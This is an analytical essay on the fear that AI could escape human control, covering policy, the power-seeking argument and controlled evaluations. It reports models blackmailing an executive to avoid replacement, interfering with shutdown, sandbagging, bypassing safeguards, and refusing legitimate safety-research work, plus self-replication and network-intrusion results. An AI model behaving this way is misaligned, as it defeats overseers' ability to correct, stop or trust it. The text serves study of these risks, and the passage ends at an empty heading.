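# The fear of building AI that escapes its makers' control: how it shapes policy and public opinion, and whether it is proportionate

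## What the fear is and how to judge whether it is proportionate

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister and the heads of two leading AI companies all warned of it. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for a slower pace of development. Hours later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for limits on how far machines may surpass people.

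The fear behind such warnings drives proposals to ban, pause or monitor the development of AI. Critics think the fear is speculative, or convenient for the companies that voice it. People who share the fear also disagree about the remedy. Amodei, for example, asks for a slower pace but in the same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What the fear covers and what it leaves out

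The fear is that developers will build an AI system that acts against them or outside their control, and that nobody will then be able to direct it, correct it or shut it down. Such a system could cause harm without intending to. Ken McCallum, director general of the security service MI5, said in October 2025 that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

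A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate divides loss of control into passive and active kinds. Passive loss happens when people stop supervising a system. Its decisions may be too fast or opaque to check, staff may trust it too much, or competition may push a firm to automate more than anyone can oversee. Active loss happens when the system itself undermines control, either because someone designed it to be hard to stop or because it pursues something its makers did not want. The active kind is the classic fear, but the passive kind looks like ordinary efficiency while it is happening.

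Altman and Brockman extend the fear to perfectly aligned AI, writing in a passage that appears in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, people could be unable to check or overrule even a machine that shared every human goal.

Fears about jobs, misuse and ordinary malfunction often accompany the fear of losing control of AI, but they need to be considered separately because they call for different remedies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) lists losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption as separate risks. An accountant who loses her job to a machine that does exactly what its owner asks is harmed, but the owner is in full control. In misuse, a person supplies the bad purpose. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology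 secretary, made that distinction in a letter to Parliament, writing that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

Malfunction is harder to distinguish from loss of control. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper of a state body that tests advanced models (since 2025 the AI Security Institute, or AISI), mentions chatbots that encouraged harmful actions or gave biased advice. It lists these under "societal harms" and treats loss of control separately, as a risk with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". A faulty chatbot can do great damage, but it does nothing to stop its developer from withdrawing or retraining it.

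### Three cases on either side of the line

Two questions sort most cases. Did a person choose the harmful act? And can people still stop the system once they want to?

If a criminal tells a model to break into a government computer and it does so, that is alarming, but it is misuse, because the model obeyed. A more obedient model would serve the attacker better, so the remedies are restricted access, built-in refusals and police work. Something like this may have happened in Britain in November 2026, when a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays benefits, to take services offline. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled the attack, though the authorities had not yet determined who was behind it, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. Burnham also told MPs that the National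 Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Such an attack would become a loss of control if the attacker released a program that he could not call back himself, since the House of Lords Library's active kind includes systems that someone deliberately makes hard to control.

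A model given a legitimate task might break its developer's limits to get the task done. An incident at OpenAI comes close to this. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, and the company then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog by a programmer, describes a more minor case in which one of his coding assistants ignored a rule written in capital letters and twice sent changes to a shared code repository.

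In both examples the system did something forbidden that no person had chosen, so this wasn't misuse. It also wasn't a full loss of control, because the people in charge noticed and could step in. How close such a case comes to the fear depends on how much the system can do before anyone notices, and on whether the damage can be undone after it is stopped. The programmer could presumably reverse two unwanted changes to his code. The damage would be harder to undo if an agent had sold shares or deleted hospital records, even if it stopped as soon as someone told it to.

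A model that resists correction is clearly part of this fear. People notice a problem and tell the system to stop, but it works against the order, for instance by hiding what it does or threatening the person who plans to replace it. The House of Lords Library cites a study in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and disobeyed commands inside an imaginary company. The researchers had invented the whole scenario, and no real people were at risk. Failed resistance in a test is a warning sign, but what people fear is a model that resists successfully in the real world.

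### The words in the debate

Writers on AI shift between two senses of *successor*. The older sense is a machine that displaces people as the most capable agent on Earth, while the engineering sense is the next AI model, which the present one may have helped to build. Business Standard uses the engineering sense when it reports a waiting period before Anthropic's models may improve their successors. So does Amodei in a remark quoted by Tech Trenches, that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future.

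*Recursive self-improvement* links the senses. In this process, AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, with people less and less involved. If this went far enough, the succession of models might end in a machine that displaced people, but that is conjecture. Evidence that one model wrote much of the code for the next does not establish that this would happen.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. It can arise from a badly chosen objective. For example, a firm that rewards a customer-service model for closing complaints may get a model that closes them unanswered. Similar mismatches are common in human offices and usually harmless. Misalignment becomes a control problem when the system can also keep people from correcting it.

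A system's *capability*, what it is able to do, is distinct from its *propensity*, what it tends to do when nobody tells it to. AISI's first public report on trends in advanced AI, in December 2025, treated the two separately. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, and no model in the tests showed "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". However, a model may underperform on a test and so conceal what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A reassuring result is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, and how much weaker depends on whether testers can detect the concealment.

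An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code runner. A chatbot that only returns text can mislead its reader, but an agent can also spend money or delete files. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a rule written for "frontier models" covers different models as better ones appear. *Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds human ability in most or all intellectual tasks. The House of Lords Library defines it as exceeding human ability in all cognitive tasks and calls such a system hypothetical. The choice between "most" and "all" matters to anyone drafting a ban, because AI may meet the first definition years before the second.

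### A short history of the idea

The older sense of successor goes back at least to 13 June 1863, when Samuel Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand, published "Darwin Among the Machines" in a local newspaper, *The Press*. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote, in the text reprinted in his *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*. Butler supposed that people would, over the ages, find themselves "the inferior race", though he imagined the machines as serene and free of jealousy or avarice. He ended by calling for war to the death against them, which a commentator at Integral World reads as partly ironic.

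Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and a plot still associated with it, in which a company manufactures artificial workers who revolt and kill almost everyone. Alan Turing discussed the prospect more calmly in a talk for a BBC radio programme, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen each other's wits, so we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

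In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine could be dangerous without rebelling. If it acted too fast for people to interrupt, it would carry out whatever purpose they had put into it, so they had better be sure it was the purpose they wanted. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Together they described misalignment and recursive self-improvement before any machine existed that could be used to test either idea.

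### Four questions about proportion

The British government has used the word "proportionate" in its AI policy since at least 2023, when it promised in a white paper to match its response to the level of risk without stifling innovation. Whether a response is proportionate depends on how probable the harm is, how large it would be, what people would give up by responding, and which mistakes they could undo.

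An estimate of the probability of losing control means little unless it specifies a date and a type of system. Experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk, according to the House of Lords Library. AISI described itself as "highly uncertain" in the letter that Burnham read to MPs. The size of the harm depends mostly on what the system can reach. A runaway agent on a sealed test server would be an inconvenience, but some experts argue that one with access to weapons or financial systems could threaten human existence. People who agree on the probability can therefore still disagree sharply about policy, because they have different disasters in mind.

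The first three questions fit into one line of arithmetic. Let *p*₀ be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *p*₁ the probability after the response, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of responding. The response is worth having when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*.

The value of a safety measure depends on how much it reduces the probability of disaster. Cutting that probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent is worth up to one-hundredth of the loss the measure guards against, which is a great deal if the loss is enormous. If one country halts AI development and its rivals continue, the probability may hardly fall, and the halt is then hard to justify however grave the danger. Much of the disagreement between people who want a halt and people who share their fear but oppose one is about *p*₁, the probability of disaster that would remain after the halt.

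Some responses to the fear are more burdensome than others. A *pause* is a short halt, a *moratorium* lasts until stated conditions are met, and a *ban* has no planned end. Monitoring is usually less burdensome, and can mean outside scrutiny of the companies or watching what a model does or writes while it works. Even the harm a short delay does to a company is disputed. The Business Times reports that Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic kept shipping products and that its shares rose about 7 per cent on the news, but concedes that a stock-index change the same day makes it hard to tell how much of the rise was due to the news.

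The arithmetic leaves out whether a mistake can be undone. A government can lift a pause next year, but nobody may be able to recall a system that has spread beyond its makers' reach. That is a strong reason for caution when more evidence is on the way, but delay could also do permanent harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine, some people will die during a delay who could have been saved. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and the consequences might be just as permanent. People who argue for restriction therefore need to account for the harm done by waiting, while those who argue against it need to explain how people would recover if the optimists were wrong.

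### Why "not yet" is different from "unfounded"

The claim that present AI systems cannot escape their makers' control applies only to the systems that existed when it was made. At the start of 2026, the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed on this claim, drawing on assessments from January and October 2025. It added that some systems had "begun to display rudimentary versions" of the abilities needed to undermine oversight. Models released since those assessments need their own tests.

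Concluding from this that the fear is unfounded requires a further premise, such as that capabilities will level off before they become dangerous, that very capable systems will have no propensity to resist, or that safety techniques will keep ahead of both. Serious people hold each of these views, and any of them might be right, but no test of a present model proves any of them. On safety techniques, AISI found "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to its letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This lack of evidence that the techniques will work does not show that they will fail.

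It is just as wrong to conclude from the possibility that a future system might escape control that one will, or that today's models are trying to. A fear can also be well founded while a particular response to it is excessive. For example, a risk of fire can justify installing a smoke alarm without justifying emptying the building.

The motives of the people who give the warning don't settle whether it is true either. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and reads it as marketing. It may have been good marketing, but a company can profit from an accurate warning as easily as from a false one. That is a reason to look for evidence that outsiders can check, and the blog's most useful complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates of the company's delay.

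## The argument that a more capable machine could turn against its makers

Wiener worried about machines with badly chosen purposes, and Good about machines that design better machines. Later writers built such worries into a single argument, which is easier to judge one premise at a time:

1. Developers will be able to build AI systems capable enough to take power from people, and will have reasons to do so.
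2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intended.
3. Many different goals give a system reason to avoid correction and gather resources.
4. People fail to correct the system in time.
5. The result is a catastrophe.

A critic can defeat this argument by refuting any one of its premises, though disaster might still come about in another way. None of the premises requires a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

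A popular short version of the argument compares people to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas developers choose how they train a model.

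### Whether anyone can build such a system

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve.

Some writers expect such systems to arrive suddenly, through recursive self-improvement. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the philosophers who defend this idea rely on assumptions about growth that they have not adequately supported. Even if one system can improve the next, later improvements may be smaller or harder to find. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of sudden progress, but it weakens Carlsmith's argument less, because he puts less weight than other writers on rapid escalation.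 His premise would still be true if ordinary research took forty years to produce the system.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute the view of AI as something like a separate species. They compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" in their sense. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat it, and a reader can accept the description without the prediction.

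Their policy advice is to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to accidents and attacks. They warn that drastic measures adopted because superintelligent AI might be hard to control would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that this argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, labour displacement and other harms of existing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion guide in September 2025 and are expanding the essay into a book. In January 2026, Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) advertised a public conversation with Kapoor about it.

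In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks the paper *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but she objects to its reasoning. In her reading, it moves from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from that to the claim that AI is normal. But a technology can spread slowly and still have new kinds of effects. Gradual change gives companies and governments longer to notice trouble, so it bears more on whether people can correct their mistakes than on whether dangerous systems are possible.

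### Whether training instils the intended goals

Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they reward a system for something they can measure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects examples of this going wrong. An agent that lost points for every visibly unwatered tomato learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it turned the brick on end.

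A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. One agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to collect keys, and it ignored the chests when researchers put it in a place full of keys.

Thorstad accepts all this but doubts that it proves much. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. The argument requires a system so badly misaligned that it would permanently disempower humanity to achieve its goals. Many of the known failures involve very simple systems, whereas language models have absorbed much of human moral understanding. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would infect every living person with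 tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The usual reply is that a system may understand what people value without pursuing it. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. The thesis is only about what is possible, so training on human writing might still make decent goals far more common than terrible ones.

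GPT-4o's answer is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a system with dangerous goals would have every reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself remarks that a system bent on disempowering people would hardly announce its plans. But critics who discount good answers for this reason still need other evidence before they conclude that the goals behind them are bad.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

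In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals will need careful design to avoid doing harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", since people don't normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, however useful that is. He uses the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more of them if it is still running next year and has more computers. It also has a reason to stop anyone from giving it a different goal, since it would then stop calculating pi. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a machine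 that might change its own goals to win a trading partner's trust.

People can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Very few people who want a little power want total and permanent power over humanity. Thorstad says defenders of the argument must show that AI systems would probably seek power to that degree, and he finds that they have shown only that power is useful.

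This objection is serious, but it depends on the system having other values that hold it back, as most people do. Whether training produces those values is the same question as before, so anyone who worries about one premise will probably worry about the other.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational machine would guard its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require it to. Once a machine abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it is not irrational for failing to pursue it. If they are right, a machine could let its developers change its goals without being irrational. That would remove one reason to expect resistance, but money, computers and staying switched on would still help the machine achieve whatever goals it has.

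### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) puts part of this reasoning into mathematics. It uses a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a limited number of states. An agent moves between the states and receives a reward *R*(*s*) for each state *s* it visits. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor *γ* between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

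Let *V*\*(*s*) be the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. Nobody knows in advance which rewards the agent will have, so Turner and colleagues average over many possibilities. Thorstad gives their definition of power as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

The subtraction leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. A state has a lot of power, in this sense, if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

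The theorem compares states by the options they leave open. Suppose that everything an agent could do from state *t* has a counterpart among the things it could do from state *s*. Then, for every *γ*,

Power(*s*) ≥ Power(*t*) for most rewards.

"Most" has a technical meaning here. For any beliefs about what the rewards are, if we swap the rewards between the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting arrangements favour *s* as favour *t*. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is likewise the best choice at least as often as moving towards the smaller one.

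A toy case shows why this matters for shutdown. Suppose a machine can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to "off", A and B. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so in the other four a machine that maximises the reward of its final state will stay on. If there were 99 states to settle in, "off" would get the highest reward in only 1 per cent of the possible orders. The machine usually stays on because switching off rules out so many alternatives, which doesn't require any fear of death.

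Turner and colleagues also prove that actions which tend to gain power do not necessarily tend to be optimal, since gaining power can be a detour from the agent's goal. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

More importantly, the theorem is about agents that always take the best possible action for their reward, and trained models don't do that. Turner and Tadepalli relax this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extending the result to many decision-making procedures that someone could redirect from one outcome to another. Even so, Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to trained systems only "insofar as" they optimise the reward from their training. They may not, because training uses rewards to adjust a model's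 behaviour, and the finished model may have learned useful habits without trying to maximise anything.

Developers also choose rewards deliberately rather than at random, then test the result and try again. Thorstad argues that counting the rearrangements of a machine's values therefore reveals little about how it will act on the values it actually has. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland now has the most options, so by the same reasoning most machines would choose to go there. That would give developers an easy way to make machines safe, unless a clever machine saw that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off and avoided it. In that case, counting states is a poor way to predict the machine's behaviour.

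Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine the argument and finds mixed support for it. He finds that even if a machine's desires are chosen at random, rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards keeping the desires it has. The second bias supports Bostrom and is in tension with Southan, Ward and Semler. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but denies that this leads straight to disempowering people. Disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with, and a machine that prefers to keep options open need not try to make them as secure as it can. Such a bias makes some choices more likely than others, but this falls well short of showing that a machine will seize power.

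### Whether people would correct it in time

People usually respond to disasters, and would probably respond to those caused by AI. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people will contain a series of worsening incidents in which AI systems, for instance, steal money or seize infrastructure. Companies would then recall products and governments would pass laws. He points out that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that people have refrained from cloning human beings.

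Carlsmith also describes how this could fail. Capabilities might advance too fast for anyone to learn from the early incidents. Safety might be expensive, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage against careless ones. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until it had a good chance of resisting successfully. This last possibility separates the fear from ordinary worries about technologies such as nuclear power, whose contamination, Carlsmith observes, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

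How much warning people get depends partly on how gradually AI develops dangerous abilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith, expects sudden jumps. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that a system which understood 90 per cent of how to build a lethal nanomachine might do no damage until it understood the rest. Carlsmith replies that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved from there. Technologies have developed in both ways, and the argument for catastrophe is much stronger if AI advances in sudden jumps, as Soares expects.

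### Whether the result would be a catastrophe

Some philosophers deny that losing power to machines would be so terrible. They suggest that the machines might be wiser than people, or that intelligence might lead all of them towards good goals. Thorstad mentions another view, that creating happy people does not make the world better, so a future without humanity need not be a loss.

Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone would produce good goals. He accepts that sharing power with AI systems may one day be right, especially if they are conscious, but wants people to choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them. If it were forced on them, people alive at the time would lose their say over their own lives, whatever one thinks about future generations. This is probably the premise that people on both sides would dispute least.

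### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
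| Some systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5 per cent, but it changes a great deal with the inputs. Nobody has measured the two quantities put at 40 per cent, which concern how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether their power-seeking grows beyond recovery. The product would rise to about 21 per cent if both were 80 per cent, and fall to 1.3 per cent if both were 20 per cent.

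When Carlsmith put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He admits that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10 per cent. He gave only the new total, so readers cannot tell from it which premises he had come to find more likely.

Soares thinks Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent was much too low. Carlsmith also wrote a version of the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, again producing a total of about 5 per cent. Soares gave the same three premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent and got 77 per cent.

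Part of his complaint is that the method commits a *multi-stage fallacy*. A cautious person hesitates to call anything nearly certain. If she gives every stage a probability of 50 per cent, three stages yield 12.5 per cent and six yield 1.6 per cent, whatever the subject. She may also forget to estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If companies have already released systems that do a trillion dollars of damage, for example, something has gone badly wrong with people's ability to cope, and the next failure is more likely than it seems today.

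Soares shows how multiplying probabilities in the same way could make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity needs twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the chances of these are 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of getting all three is 22.5 per cent. These aren't his real estimates, and Carlsmith replies that people might survive without all three. Carlsmith adds that some predictions really do require several things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you.

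The objection shows that the final probability depends on how the argument is divided. But this doesn't explain most of the gap between 5 and 77 per cent, since the two men disagree just as sharply about the three-premise version. That version is an imperfect check, however, because Carlsmith says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions. Their larger disagreement is about how hard it is to make these systems safe, and whether people would recover if they failed.

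### How much theory can settle

In theory, a machine with a harmless goal could resist correction because it recognizes that correction would interfere with that goal. This scenario is coherent and requires no malice, but theory can't establish when such a machine will exist or how likely it is. The argument doesn't depend on a particular date, and Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already share his concern, and that detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong. Better estimates will have to come from evidence about how actual systems behave.

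## Controlled tests of whether current systems can or do resist their makers

Researchers test a system's capability by telling it exactly what they want, giving it tools and time, and counting how often it succeeds. They test its propensity by giving it an ordinary job with an opportunity to do something its developer would forbid, then watching what it does without being asked.

The tests also fail in different ways. A capability test can underestimate a model that might have succeeded with better tools or a larger budget. A propensity test depends on a situation invented by the researchers, and the model may detect that it is invented.

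### Whether a model could copy itself

A system that could spread across the internet by copying itself would be very hard to shut down. AISI tests for this ability with RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into 20 tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of 11 of these tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

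AISI still thought these models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. The leading models were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on the new computers and keep their access.

If replication had four independent stages and a model managed each of them 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. If it could try ten times, it would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate is therefore much safer when someone is watching for the first failed attempt and can prevent more.

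AISI found no evidence that any model had tried to replicate itself spontaneously. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It found none in which a model wrote about intending to underperform, though a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. Such a search can miss a model that underperforms without writing down its reasons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, Astra could underperform without detection when researchers told it to.

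### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It first works out how long each task takes a skilled person. It then gives the tasks to the model and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

P(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, and METR calls *h* the model's 50 per cent *time horizon*. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. The tasks are mostly well-defined technical work, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model could replace someone for two hours in an ordinary office.

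In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the increase from minutes to hours. In May, METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

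METR warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails. If it completes nearly all of them, a horizon of 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one of 60. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a minimum, and similar scores from later models would not show that progress had stopped.

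AISI applied the same method to hacking tasks. The horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months or faster. In May 2026, AISI reported that the horizon was doubling more quickly and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Longer horizons matter for control because a system that can complete longer tasks alone can do more before anyone checks on it.

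### A network that AISI expected to hold

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, the network had no planted route for an attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts.

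Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the models only an objective. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

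AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they showed in the test.

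The models did what AISI asked, so the result is at least as relevant to misuse as to loss of control. It still bears on the fear of losing control, because people who say a runaway system could not get far usually assume that ordinary computer security would stop it, and here the specialists who built the obstacle misjudged how long it would last.

### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

The best-known tests of whether models tend to resist control date from 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the blackmail study that the House of Lords Library cited, researchers at Anthropic and their colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of email at an invented company. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's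 GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

The researchers varied the scenario to see what triggered the behaviour. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new plans could set it off. When the researchers removed both, the behaviour stopped. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it. The researchers acknowledged that they had left the models few other options and that they knew of no similar case in real use.

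Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had not used blackmail in this test. That is an improvement, but the scenario was famous by then, and a model that has learned to behave well in a familiar situation may still misbehave in a new one.

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, studied shutdown more directly. It gave models simple mathematical problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they continued. In its early results, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade explicitly told o3 to allow the shutdown, the model still interfered in 7 of 100. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish extended the work in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They found that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes interfered despite an explicit instruction, and that the rate in some conditions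 reached 97 per cent.

This looks like the self-protection that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and may have been unsure which order took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they told the models that the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared.

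Their result makes a survival instinct a poor explanation of the experiment. It is less reassuring about control, because people often give unclear orders, and someone who needs to stop a machine quickly may not have time to write clearer ones.

AISI has tested whether later models resist in a different way, by sabotaging AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research. Open refusals like these can be a nuisance, but they are visible to the developer.

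### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

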